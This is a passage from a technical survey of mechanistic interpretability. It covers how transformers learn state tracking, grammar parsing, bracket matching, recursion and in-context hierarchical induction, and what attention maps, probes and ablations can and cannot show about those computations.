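A head can't count the odd moves just by attending to them, because an average over five of them looks the same as an average over fifty. In the counter that Liu and colleagues designed, a padding token absorbs the rest of the attention, so the head's output grows with the count. Five swaps in eight moves would give 5/16, and the feed-forward network would need to have learned that this value means "odd". Li and colleagues identified the parity heads by their attention alone, so it remains unknown how those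 heads count.

It is less clear what the parity-first networks compute besides parity. With three objects, the vectors for the six rows form a triangular prism, with the even rows on one triangle and the odd rows on the other. With five objects, the vectors form four clusters in a three-dimensional view. The cluster depends on where the first object ends up, but two of its five possible places share a cluster. Li and colleagues suspect that this part of the computation is brittle and may rely on memorization.

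### The tree in the attention maps

In the associative networks, attention becomes sparser in later layers and forms a tree-like pattern. Li and colleagues drew this pattern for three sample inputs, starting from the last position in the final layer and working back. They kept a connection between two positions only if some head gave it a weight above 0.95 and it was among the three strongest into the position doing the reading and the ten strongest from the position being read. In the resulting graphs, connections in later layers span longer distances, and the positions they read from are further apart.

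The graphs also contain redundant and crossing reads. Li and colleagues think several trees overlap, because each position has to produce its own answer and many positions use the same stored blocks. This is plausible, but the threshold also affects which reads the graphs show. At 0.95, each head can contribute at most one read per position, and any read that a network spreads over two positions is left out.

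Deleting single vectors gives better evidence. Li and colleagues set the vector at one position and layer to zero and measured the damage to the final answer. In the early layers, deleting the vector at almost any position badly damaged the answer. In later layers, the positions that mattered were increasingly far apart, and near the output no single earlier position was essential. In the eight-move tree, positions 2, 4, 6 and 8 matter after the first layer, but only 4 and 8 matter after the second.

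They also deleted runs of positions just before the last one. The length of the runs that the network could lose without harm grew exponentially from layer to layer. This also fits a scan, because once position 8 holds the product of moves 5 to 8, the network no longer needs positions 5 to 7. Both kinds of deletion gave these patterns in both families. Together, these results are causal evidence for cache sites at widening intervals, although zeros are an unnatural replacement for the deleted values.

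### What cutting single reads would add

Li and colleagues stress that their signatures are "necessary, but not sufficient" for the algorithms. Any network that runs the scan must show them, but so might one that does something else or something more complicated. Prefix patching replaces many positions at once, so it shows how far information has travelled but not which position supplied it. Deleting a position shows that something there matters, but not which positions read from it or what information they use.

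Blocking individual reads would test the tree itself. In the eight-move example, suppose a researcher blocks the last position's read from position 4 in the third layer. If the tree is right and blocking the read only removes moves 1 to 4, the network should answer CAB, the result of moves 5 to 8 alone. A better test would leave the read in place but replace the block that position 4 holds, "swap 2–3", with "shift left" from another sequence. The right shift from moves 5 to 8 would then undo the left shift, so the network should answer ABC. If it still answers BAC, the information reaches the last position by another route.

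In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes could decode how deeply brackets were nested, yet removing that information left accuracy on the harder tests unchanged. Blocking attention to the one bracket the network needed made accuracy collapse.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied language models that had learned to write down the state after each move. They edited the internal value of a written state without changing the text. On two tasks with eight states each, the model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for comparable random edits. In one task, cutting a single read in layer 22 removed 94% of the edit's effect, while a matched control cut did little. In the other, no single component accounted for more than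 24% of the effect, but four reads together accounted for 68.7%. Cutting one branch of a learned tree might therefore do little damage even if the network relies on the tree, so a test should also cut groups of reads.

### Longer sequences, and what decides the algorithm

Both families track the objects almost perfectly up to roughly the training length, then fail abruptly. Li and colleagues recorded the length at which accuracy fell below 98%. This length was the same for the row and its parity in associative networks, but longer for parity in parity-first networks. Associative networks generally stayed accurate on longer sequences, and also learned faster and reached a lower loss.

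Twelve layers of doubling would cover 4,096 moves, so depth doesn't explain the abrupt failure. But a network trained on 100 moves never has to read a block 128 positions back, so training doesn't teach it to. Counting has a similar weakness. When Liu and colleagues trained transformers to track parity alone, the networks made more errors on inputs whose counts were rare in training, even at the same length.

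A network's behaviour early in training indicates which algorithm it will eventually use. Parity-first networks learn the parity for all 100 positions before they learn the rows, whereas associative networks improve at both together. Li and colleagues used this difference to classify most of their runs after 10,000 steps, without waiting for the full patching and probing results.

The algorithm a network learned depended on its architecture and starting weights, but hardly on its size. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-first algorithms, whether or not they had already been trained on text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had been trained on text and the parity-first algorithm if they started from random weights.

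A short intermediate task could override these tendencies:

- **Predicting parity first** led both GPT-2 and Pythia to the parity-first algorithm, including Pythia models that would otherwise have become associative.
- **Predicting the next token in artificial documents** made networks with random starting weights associative every time. The documents consisted of the six moves for three objects, with some moves more common under certain topics.
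- **Predicting random moves** changed nothing, so the statistical structure of the documents must matter and not just practice with the symbols.

Gradually lengthening the sequences from 10 to 100 moves had no clear effect either. Of five GPT-2 runs, two became associative and three became parity-first. All five could handle 25 moves perfectly, and the two groups differed only after that.

### Networks that stop at parity

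Later work suggests that transformers learn the scan less readily than these results might imply. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) trained small transformers from scratch, mostly with four layers, also on 100 moves and with the correct answer given at every position. Beyond a short initial stretch, the networks reliably predicted only the parity of the order. They were right about 33% of the time with three objects and about 8% with four, as expected from picking at random among the three or twelve orders with the correct parity. Shuffling the earlier moves hardly changed their predictions.

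Limited depth may be part of the reason, because four rounds of pairing cover only 16 moves. One four-object network reliably tracked only the first nine moves, even after five million training steps. But limited depth can't explain why networks failed with three objects, because tracking three objects doesn't require a tree. These networks seem to have stopped after the first stage of the parity-first algorithm.

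The networks also learned partial information other than parity. When the moves were limited to even rearrangements of four objects, parity never changed, so it was useless. The network instead sorted the twelve possible rows into three classes of four. It identified the right class 99.96% of the time and the right row 24.98% of the time.

Zhang and Li also point out that knowing only where object A is makes it possible to track A move by move, but not to combine blocks. If A is in place 2 and the next move swaps places 2 and 3, A is now in place 3. But suppose one block takes A from place 1 to place 2, and the summary of the next block records only that it takes an object from place 1 to place 3. A is in place 2 when the second block begins, so the summary can't be used to work out where A ends up. Parities can be combined across blocks, since two odd blocks make an even one.

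In the main survey, transformers settled only on partial knowledge that can be combined across blocks. Recurrent networks, which update a stored state after every move, also passed through stages that work only move by move, and several went on to exact tracking. This difference fits the idea that transformers combine blocks, but the evidence is indirect because counting moves without regard to order can also produce most of the partial knowledge.

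Two other 2026 papers report similar results. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) trained transformers with 275 million parameters on sequences of up to 256 variable assignments. The transformers didn't fully learn the hardest level, which includes swaps between variables, even at the lengths used in training. Recurrent networks did, though they too had trouble with much longer sequences. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) wrote the shuffling task as code that prints the state from time to time. Transformers again failed where suitable recurrent networks succeeded.

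The amount of feedback may explain some of the gap. Li and colleagues gave their networks the correct row after every move during training, so even a short block was useful as soon as the network could compute it. When Liu and colleagues revealed the row at only some positions during training, transformers did much worse with five objects, while a recurrent network was unaffected. These results don't contradict the evidence for a scan in the networks that learned exact tracking, but they limit how often we should expect to find one.

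The strongest language models also struggle with long enough sequences. In tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* found accuracy at chance on its two hardest levels once inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) gave ten models five documents, each with 1,000 swaps between rooms. Three models solved all five by reasoning alone, and five models solved at most one. These tests check only final answers, so they don't show whether a model uses a scan internally.

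*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) probed language models without task-specific training as they tracked the contents of boxes through a series of changes. If a model applied the changes one after another, probes should find a box's earlier contents in earlier layers and its later contents in later ones. The probes found no such order. The models seem to combine the changes in parallel at the last token, which is evidence against one change per layer but doesn't show that they combine the changes in a tree. Boxes are also easier to track than shuffled objects, because the text names the items and boxes involved, and a model can often find the answer without composing every change before it.

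## Brackets and grammars: a tree in the data need not appear in the attention

A list of shuffles is flat, so any tree over it comes from how the network groups the moves. Sentences, formulas and computer programs already have a tree structure because their phrases or brackets are nested. A network trained on such text could build an attention tree of the same shape, with a cache site for every phrase. Researchers who looked for such a tree in 2023 reached very different conclusions about how much can be learned from attention maps.

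### A grammar in five lines

A context-free grammar is a set of rules that replace one symbol with a sequence of others. Some symbols appear in the text, while others are hidden and only organise it. Applying the rules again and again produces a tree. As *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) explains, its leaves are the text and its inner nodes are the hidden structure. Here is a small grammar, with the hidden symbols in capitals:

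```
S → A B
S → B A
A → x y
A → y y
B → x y x
```

Starting from S, these rules produce exactly four strings: xyxyx, yyxyx, xyxxy and xyxyy. The first and last begin with the same four letters but have different trees. The string xyxyx splits into the phrases xy and xyx, while xyxyy splits into xyx and yy. After four letters, a reader can't know whether the first phrase ended at the second letter or the third. Brackets don't cause this problem, because a reader can immediately match each closing bracket to its opening bracket.

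The textbook method for such strings is dynamic programming, which works out short stretches first, stores the results and combines them into longer ones. Let $D(i,j,a)$ mean that symbol $a$ can produce the letters from $i+1$ to $j$. Then for every rule $a \to b\,c$,

$$D(k,i,b)\ \text{and}\ D(i,j,c)\ \Rightarrow\ D(k,j,a).$$

For xyxyx, the stored results are:

| Letters | Text | Symbol that can produce it | Part of the final tree |
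|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | xy | A | yes |
| 1–3 | xyx | B | no |
| 3–4 | xy | A | no |
| 3–5 | xyx | B | yes |
| 1–5 | xyxyx | S | yes |

A transformer with a causal mask can't compute the result for a phrase before the position of the phrase's last letter. If it stores the result there, the result for A is at position 2 and the result for B is at position 5, so forming S takes one attention step from position 5 to position 2. A network that parses this way should therefore have heads that attend from the end of one phrase to the end of the phrase before it.

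### Phrases stored where they end

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, looked for such heads in networks with the architecture of GPT-2 small. They wrote seven grammars with six levels below the root and rules of two or three symbols. In the hardest grammar, each of those levels has only three symbols, which makes the phrases difficult to tell apart. Half of its strings are longer than about 250 letters, and Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that it can produce more than $10^{80}$ strings, so a network can't memorise the language. A grammar derived from parsed English sentences was much easier, and a network with 135,000 parameters learned it well enough that about 95% of its output was grammatical.

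Training showed the networks only the letters. Allen-Zhu and Li then used linear probes on the last layer to predict, for each letter, which hidden symbol lies above it at each level. These are the accuracies, in percent, for the hardest grammar:

| Network | Lowest hidden level | Second | Third | Fourth | Just below the root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT-2 | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |
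| Rotary position encodings | 100 | 97.7 | 95.2 | 93.3 | 94.2 |
| Fixed, uniform attention | 100 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| Untrained | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

These probes could combine vectors from the whole string. Narrower probes, which read only the last letter of a phrase or that letter and its two neighbours, also recovered the phrase's symbol accurately. So the networks store their results where dynamic programming would need them. Probes can read symbols near the text in earlier layers than symbols near the root, as we would expect if the network builds phrases from the bottom up.

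The attention maps are harder to read because the weights depend mainly on the distance between two letters. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore subtracted each head's average weight for that distance from the observed weight. For example, if a head gives 0.10 on average to the letter three places back, but gives 0.16 from position 5 to position 2 in xyxyx, the remainder is 0.06. The remainders were largest for letters that end a phrase, particularly when the letter attending to them also ended one. They were also larger for the nearest phrase end than for more distant ones. Different layers specialised in different levels of the grammar.

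Allen-Zhu and Li call this strong evidence that the networks largely mimic dynamic programming, although they consider it nearly impossible to identify which of the many possible versions a network runs. The network stores and reads information where dynamic programming would need it to, but all of the evidence is correlational. They didn't remove any of the heads that favour phrase ends, or replace what the network stores at a phrase end. A direct test would replace the vector at the end of a phrase with one from a string where that stretch belongs to a different symbol, and check whether the network continues the string to fit that symbol.

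Their own comparison networks are a reason for caution. In the network with fixed attention, the eight heads in each layer always average the previous 1, 3, 7 and so on up to 255 letters. The weights are the same for every string, so no head can attend selectively to the end of a phrase. Yet the probes recover the hidden symbols about as well as in the network with rotary encodings. On the hardest grammar, the fixed network's predictions were closer to the true probabilities than the standard network's, with an average divergence of 0.0011 compared with 0.0046. The best network, whose attention could depend on both content and relative distance, had a divergence of 0.0004.

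Selective reading thus seems to help, but a network can achieve most of the same performance without it. Stacked averages over windows of growing length resemble hand-designed dilated convolutions, and the feed-forward networks can extract the relevant information from each average. The vectors then contain the tree of phrases, even though the attention maps look the same for every sentence.

### How matched brackets cancel out

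Bracket strings make it possible to prove how far attention patterns can differ from the structure of the data. In these strings, "[()]" is correct but "([)]" is not. The innermost open bracket determines which closing bracket may come next. Programmers keep track of it with a stack, a pile where only the top item can be removed. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that resemble a stack, because each position attends to the last unmatched opening bracket.

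*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that a two-layer transformer doesn't need such a head, even if its first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth. In the string "[(())", only the square bracket is still open. Let $p$, $q$ and $r$ be three vectors that point in different directions.

| Bracket | [ | ( | ( | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
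| Depth of its pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| What the head copies | $p$ | $q$ | $r$ | $-r$ | $-q$ |

The head in the second layer can give an equal weight of one sixth to each of the five brackets and the marker that opens the string. The vectors copied from each matched pair cancel, so the total is $p/6$. Layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales vectors, removes the factor of one sixth. The resulting vector identifies an open square bracket at depth 1, so the network can determine that "]" is the only closing bracket allowed. If several brackets are open, several vectors remain, and the feed-forward network selects the one for the deepest bracket.

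Averaging destroyed the order of the digits in the first section's toy multiplication, but it does no harm here because the first layer has labelled every bracket with its depth. Finding the depth doesn't take selective attention either, since it is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones.

Wen and colleagues also prove that cancellation is necessary for networks of this kind if they are to handle strings of every length. Suppose that a matched pair left behind some vector $s$, and let $v$ be the sum over all other brackets. After $\beta$ copies of the pair, the normalised output is

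$$\frac{v + \beta s}{\lVert v + \beta s \rVert},$$

which approaches $s/\lVert s \rVert$ as $\beta$ grows. The information in $v$ about which bracket is open fades away, and the network starts to make errors. So $s$ has to be zero.

This condition barely constrains the attention map. A head may give an opening bracket three times the weight of its partner, provided that it copies a vector three times as long from the partner. Only the ratio between the two weights must stay the same for every closing bracket that attends to the pair. Stack-like maps can satisfy this, as can uniform maps and a huge variety with no recognisable pattern. For networks that are only nearly optimal on strings of length $N$, a weaker condition requires the effect of a matched pair to shrink in proportion to $1/N$.

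The construction that proves the condition sufficient needs a feed-forward part with six layers instead of the usual two, so the proof might describe networks that training never produces.

### What training produces

Wen and colleagues trained two-layer networks with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two types of bracket and a maximum depth of four. All the networks predicted the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time. Most of their second-layer attention maps didn't look like a stack, and the maps changed with the random starting weights, the learning rate and the position encoding. Networks with attention fixed to be uniform reached more than 99% accuracy.

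The disagreement between two maps is the sum of the squared differences between their weights on a 16-bracket string. Across 40 sets of starting weights, networks with position encodings differed by 2.20 on average and networks without them by 2.27, compared with 2.85 for random maps. The random maps are diffuse, so 2.85 isn't the maximum. Two maps that each focused on a single bracket per row, and never on the same one, would differ by about 30. Still, if training had reliably led to one pattern, the difference would have been close to zero. It dropped to 0.24 in networks that received each bracket's type and depth ready-made, which suggests that much of the variety comes from the many ways a first layer can prepare the input to the second.

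These networks had not learned a fully general method, and their accuracy was far from perfect on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. During training, Wen and colleagues then put matched brackets in front of a string and penalised the network if this changed its predictions for the rest. The penalty made matched pairs cancel more completely and improved accuracy on long strings. Cancellation is therefore a better guide to whether a network has learned the language than the appearance of its attention maps, and one can test it by changing the input.

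Clear attention patterns can also mislead. Wen and colleagues trained other networks to copy a string of brackets, which requires no information from other positions because the residual stream already carries each token up through the layers. In a four-layer network that copied with more than 96% accuracy, one head attended only to closing brackets and another singled out one type of bracket, but neither pattern explains how the network copies.

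Inspecting weights has a similar limit. Wen and colleagues prove that one can approximate any transformer by deleting weights from a much larger random one, so two networks that compute entirely different functions can have identical values in whichever weight matrix one examines. Such networks can exist, but the proof doesn't show that training produces them.

These results undermine any explanation based on a single head's attention map or a single weight matrix. As Wen and colleagues point out, it may still be possible to explain a particular network by tracing a whole circuit. Stack-like reads can also still affect a network's output. In the bracket networks of the previous section, blocking attention to the one bracket that mattered made accuracy collapse.

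Removing heads doesn't fully settle the matter, because the results depend on how it is done. Wen and colleagues compare two earlier studies of language networks. When researchers disabled one head and left the others unchanged, the most important heads usually had no recognisable pattern. When researchers removed many heads and let the rest adapt through further training, most of the remaining heads had a recognisable role. The second method finds heads sufficient for the task, but it also changes the original network.

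### The right memory cell without a peak in the map

An attention map can also become unreadable as the task grows. A June 2026 blog post, *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow*, describes a transformer that receives an address and a row of memory cells, each holding one bit, and has to output the bit stored at that address. Flipping the addressed bit flipped the output about 99.5% of the time, while flipping any other bit changed the output about 0.5% of the time.

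With a small memory, the mechanism was easy to see. One layer gathered the address, and in the next layer the attention peaked at the addressed cell. With a larger memory, attention from the final position hardly concentrated on the correct cell for most addresses, even though the flip test shows that the answer depended almost entirely on that cell.

Scaling the weights by the length of the copied vectors, as Elhage and colleagues do, wouldn't fully solve this problem, because the lookup also depends on small contributions from several heads and layers.

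Activation patching made the route visible again. The author ran the network once normally and once with the addressed bit flipped, then restored the normal residual stream in the flipped run, one layer and position at a time. The positions where this brought back the original answer moved from the addressed cell towards the output position over successive layers. The post also reports two plausible explanations that failed when tested: that one layer refines a lookup begun by earlier layers, and that the heads divide the addresses among themselves.

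### Networks that walk through a tree

To traverse a tree, a network must process it explicitly and write down its nodes in a certain order. Take a tree with "a" at the root, "c" on the left and "t" on the right. A preorder traversal visits the root before its branches and gives a, c, t. An inorder traversal visits the left branch, then the root, then the right branch, and gives c, a, t. Both are recursive, meaning that the same rule applies to each branch, to its branches, and so on.

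In *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?*, Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on both tasks. Each had a two-layer encoder that reads the whole tree and a two-layer decoder that writes the answer and can attend to both the encoder and its own output. The networks handled preorder traversal on trees with unfamiliar shapes but failed completely at inorder traversal.

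The difference comes from the notation, which lists each root before its branches. To produce a preorder traversal, the network only has to copy the names and skip the brackets. In the attention maps, later heads mostly attended to the next name to be copied, which fits this explanation. For an inorder traversal, the network has to hold back each root until it has finished the left branch, so it must keep track of which roots are still waiting once branches have branches of their own. Success at preorder traversal is therefore no evidence that a network has learned recursion.

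Zhang and colleagues also split the traversal into single steps that each unfold one level of the tree. A network trained on such a step did well, even though the same design failed at the whole inorder task. To see how these networks worked, they used activation patching on one head at a time and measured how much each patch restored the right answer at seven moments, such as the end of a left branch or the insertion of a root.

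The most important heads were usually those through which the decoder reads the encoder. Heads that read the decoder's own output mattered more later in the answer and on deeper trees. At the end of a left branch, an important head attended back to the root that the network had to write next. The network used different methods for shallow and deep cases, so it doesn't seem to apply one rule at every depth.

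Zhang and colleagues describe the patching results as suggestive causal evidence that doesn't reveal the full circuit. Patching identified which heads matter, but the researchers inferred what those heads do from their attention maps. Patching encoder heads one at a time had hardly any effect, which could mean that they do little or that they can replace one another.

Their evidence is stronger for a simpler recursive task, adding one to a binary number. In one version, the network read and wrote the digits from right to left, so it had to write zeros until it wrote the first 1, then copy the remaining digits. One head in the last layer attended to 1s that the network had already written, apparently to detect when copying should start. To test this, the researchers changed a written 0 to a 1, and the network correctly copied the remaining digits from there in about 93% of cases.

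When the digits were in the usual order, tests of this kind showed that the network looked for the start of the final run of 1s. It copied everything before the last 0, wrote a 1 in place of that 0 and filled the remaining places with zeros, which turns 1011 into 1100. This shortcut fails for a number like 111, which has no 0 to change and needs an extra digit. The network got all such numbers wrong, and 91% of its errors were answers with one zero too few. The specialised head in this version appeared only when the learning rate was high enough. Networks trained at a lower rate could also learn the task, but they followed the shortcut less consistently on longer numbers.

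Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2024) extend this work in *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion* and again find shortcuts in place of full recursion. Training the network on more of the rare numbers fixed only part of the problem.

### What an attention map can establish

An attention map supports some conclusions without any intervention. If a head gives a position almost no weight, and the vector it would copy from there isn't unusually long, then the head copied almost nothing from that position on that input. But the output may still depend on the token there. For example, an induction head that attends to what followed an earlier "Elinor" gives little weight to what follows any other name. If we changed one of those names to "Elinor", the head would attend to what follows it, and the answer could change.

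An attention map can also serve as a kind of probe. A head computes its weights from the vectors at the two positions, so if the weights still follow the ends of phrases after we subtract the effect of distance, the vectors must contain something that correlates with phrase ends. It could be a rough clue, such as a letter that often comes last. The map also doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses what the head copies.

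Inferences about the algorithm are much less secure. A network can show a tree-shaped attention pattern without computing its answer along that tree, or use the structure of the data without showing such a pattern. The averaged maps of the multiplication network are therefore weaker evidence for a tree than the causal scrubbing of the deduction heads.

A simple first test of any proposed tree is to replace a head's attention weights on each input with their average over many inputs. If accuracy doesn't drop, it didn't depend on the part of the pattern that varies with the input. When the reads always go to the same positions, as in multiplication, averaging changes little, so one would have to block those reads instead.

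## Language models learning nested patterns from their context

Most of the networks discussed so far learned one task from many examples. Pretrained language models can also learn a new pattern from a single prompt, without changing their weights. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models can do this when the pattern is nested, with small chunks that combine into larger ones. They also traced part of the mechanism to particular attention heads.

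### Chunks within chunks

Saanum and colleagues drew a few random tokens from a model's vocabulary and arranged them in several fixed orders, which they call second-order chunks. With three tokens, the chunks might be α = abc, β = bca and γ = cba. A second-order sequence repeats these chunks in random order, so the next chunk is unpredictable. The rest of a chunk is predictable once it is clear which one has begun. The current token alone isn't enough to predict the next one, because c follows b in α but a follows b in γ.

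Third-order chunks are fixed arrangements of the smaller ones, such as ψ = βαγ and Ω = γαβ. In a sequence of these, most transitions between small chunks become predictable too. Suppose a prompt contains ψ, then Ω, then the beginning of ψ again:

```
ψ:  b c a   a b c   c b a
Ω:  c b a   a b c   b c a
ψ:  b c a   a b c   ?
```

The next token is c, because γ follows α in ψ. In Ω, β follows α, so the same three tokens lead to b. The current token, c, has already occurred seven times, and an induction head that treated all seven alike would find the right answer after only one of them. Matching more of the preceding tokens narrows the choice:

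| Tokens that have to match | Earlier matches | What followed them |
|---|---|---|
| c | 7 | a three times, b three times, c once |
| b c | 5 | a three times, b once, c once |
| a b c | 3 | a, b and c once each |
| a a b c | 2 | b and c once each |
| c a a b c | 1 | c |

The deciding token is the c in the middle of β, four places back. To use it, the network needs some record of the larger context at the last position.

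The main tests used longer sequences. The second-order sequences had 256 tokens, made of four chunks of eight tokens, each repeated eight times, and the third-order sequences had 512. Three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict the sequences accurately at both levels as they processed the prompt. The tokens were random, so the models couldn't have relied on memorised text.

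### Induction heads that choose among matches

Saanum and colleagues first identified each model's induction heads with the usual test on repeated random tokens. They then measured how often each head attended to a successor from the right kind of chunk. For third-order sequences, they looked only at predictable transitions between small chunks and counted attention as correct only if it went to an earlier copy of the same larger chunk.

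Every model had several adaptive induction heads in later layers, which got better at this as the prompt went on. Static induction heads, in earlier layers, spread their attention over right and wrong successors alike.

Saanum and Schulz (2025) showed the change in a single head in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, a forerunner of the study. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B three scrambled versions of a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III*, each three times in mixed order. One head in layer 15 attended evenly to all versions during the first three repetitions, then mostly to the version that matched the current one. They suggest that an adaptive learning mechanism, perhaps with a prediction error signal, explains the change. But a fixed rule that prefers longer matches might produce much the same pattern, since no head can attend to a matching version before one has occurred.

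The proposed circuit works by such matching:

1. Some heads attend from each token to the one before it, or to several before it, and copy what they find. The earlier position has already received information from its own predecessors, so repeating this over several layers carries a longer run of tokens forward.
2. Each position therefore comes to represent its token together with some of its past. In the example, the last position could represent "c a a b c".
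3. The position just after an earlier c also holds the run that led up to it. In the first line that run is "c a a b c", and in the second it is "b a a b c".
4. An adaptive induction head compares the current run with these stored runs, attends most to the best match, and copies the token there.

The comparison can be approximate. The successor in the first line matches on five tokens and the one in the second line on four. If each matching token added 2 to the score before softmax, the first successor would get about 7.4 times ($e^2$) as much attention as the second.

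### Context-matching heads

To find the heads that carry the context, Saanum and colleagues trained a linear probe on each head's output, averaged over a chunk, to predict whether the previous chunk was of the same kind. They call a head "context-matching" if a probe can do this. Probes on several heads were more than 90% accurate for small chunks, where chance is 50%. Accuracy for larger chunks was lower but still well above chance, and it rose with model size. Heads that encoded larger chunks were always in later layers than those that encoded small chunks best.

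This order is consistent with two explanations. The models may first recognise small chunks and then build larger ones from them, or they may simply collect longer runs of tokens, which would also take more layers. As the example shows, matching a long enough run gives the right answer without any label for β or ψ. The probe doesn't distinguish between these explanations because it detects whether neighbouring chunks match, not which chunks they are.

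Two heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B illustrate the patterns. Head 13-4 (head 4 in layer 13, counting from zero) attends to the previous token, while head 14-8 attends to several preceding tokens at once. Head 13-4 looks like an ordinary previous-token head in its attention map, yet a probe can recover the match between chunks from its output. The vector it reads from the previous position has already passed through thirteen layers.

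### What the ablations changed

Saanum and colleagues tested both parts of the circuit by setting heads' outputs to zero. Removing all induction heads reduced the two smaller Qwen2.5 models to chance performance. The 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little or no effect.

They then removed every context-matching head with a probe accuracy above 85%. Prediction accuracy dropped sharply in all three models, and the induction heads attended less often to successors from the right chunk, at both levels of nesting. For comparison, they removed the same number of heads chosen at random from those with little information about the chunks, making a new selection for each of 32 sequences. The damage was much smaller, and almost negligible in the smallest model. The main results also held in Gemma2-2B, Llama3.2-3B,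 SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-0.6B.

The drop in accuracy may have a simpler explanation. Some context-matching heads are previous-token heads, which ordinary induction heads need to find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that removing eight previous-token heads from Pythia 1B cut accuracy on repeated random tokens from 4.05% to zero, while removing random heads left it at 4.40%. The starting accuracy is very low, but one would expect this result from the basic induction mechanism.

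A test of one pair of heads deals with this objection. Saanum and colleagues removed only head 13-4 and measured the attention of head 14-3, an induction head in the next layer, on 84 random second-order sequences. Head 14-3 still attended mostly to successors of the current token, but its attention to successors from the right chunk fell close to the chance level of 33%. So head 13-4 supplies the information that 14-3 uses to choose among successors, while some other head must supply the information it uses to find them.

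This is the best evidence for the circuit, because the intervention changed the specific behaviour that the hypothesis predicts and left a closely related one intact. Removing another head of layer 13 as a control would strengthen the evidence. The test also used only small chunks, where two or three tokens often identify the chunk, so it provides little evidence of how far back the head's information reaches.

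Activation patching could test the longer route. In the example, β in the third line and γ in the second both end in a, but the tokens before that a differ. One could copy the middle-layer vector at the a that ends γ to the position of the a that ends β. If the context travels forward through that position, the model should process the last c as if it followed γα instead of βα, and its prediction should change from c to b.

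### From random tokens to prose

Saanum and colleagues also tested the heads on ordinary sentences. In one prompt, the writer mentions San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, then writes that after seeing the Alamo they realised how much they liked "San". An adaptive head, 19-3, attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while a static head attended about equally to both. The adaptive head's preference held on average over 32 prompts, made by writing each of 16 sentences with the two options in both orders.

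Matching runs of tokens can't fully explain these cases. In another prompt, the writer has cousins called David Chen and David Lee and needs the one whose surname has three letters. Nothing just before the final "David" matches the words before "David Lee", so the head's query must contain information about meaning, which the proposed circuit doesn't explain.

In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) found similar evidence in Mistral-7B by recording where all 1,024 heads attended in passages from four novels. He compared each head's attention to what followed earlier matches with its average attention at the same distance.

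| Length of the match | All heads | Head 0 in layer 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 1.71 times | 20.7 times |
| 2 tokens | 3.80 times | 176.3 times |
| 3 or more | 4.6 times | 147.0 times |

Longer matches attract more attention, as the circuit requires, but most of the increase comes when the match grows from one token to two. On prose, at least, these averages show little evidence that any heads distinguish a four-token match from a five-token one.

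Oskin also studied 16 heads that copy from an earlier occurrence of the current word. The heads chose the same occurrence as a simple longest-match rule only about half the time. In about a tenth of cases, the heads were right and the rule was wrong. In those cases, the occurrence they chose usually shared no preceding token with the current text. For example, the heads completed "to pay the" with "coach", from "to tell the coach" earlier in the same scene. Oskin didn't ablate any heads, so this evidence is observational.

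### A map of the channels between heads

Tracing one pair of heads at a time is slow. Wang started instead from the weights of the whole model, without choosing a behaviour first. For two heads in different layers, let $W = W_O W_V$ be the matrix that turns what the earlier head reads into what it writes. Let $R$ be the matrix through which the later head forms its attention scores or its output. The coupling coefficient is

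$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\,\lVert W \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If one head writes in a single direction and the other reads in a single direction, $C$ is 1 when the directions coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular, and about 0.71 when they are 45 degrees apart. Random orientation gives an average $C^2$ of one over the length of the residual stream's vectors, or 1/768 in GPT-2 small.

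Nearly half of GPT-2 small's head pairs are clearly above chance, so beating chance is too weak a criterion for a link. Wang compared each pair with others of the same channel (query, key or value) and the same distance in layers, and kept only the outliers, 1,051 of 28,512 candidates. The previous-token head L4H11 (head 11 in layer 4) writes most strongly into the keys of all five known induction heads.

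In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) object that this kind of score favours the few directions with the largest weights. Their alternative gives equal weight to every direction that two heads share. The two scores agree well over all pairs, but hardly at all among pairs in the top 3% on either score, so individual links in the map are uncertain.

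### Removing a whole community

A standard algorithm divided the map of GPT-2 small into five communities, which are groups with unusually many links among their members. One community has 30 heads, including all five induction heads. Wang mean-ablated this community on prompts made of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The copying gain is how much better the model predicts the copy than the original tokens. As controls, Wang used five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the community.

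| Heads removed | Copying gain lost | Median for random sets |
|---|---|---|
| The five induction heads | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| L4H11 alone | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| The other 24 heads | 13.5% | 5.6% |
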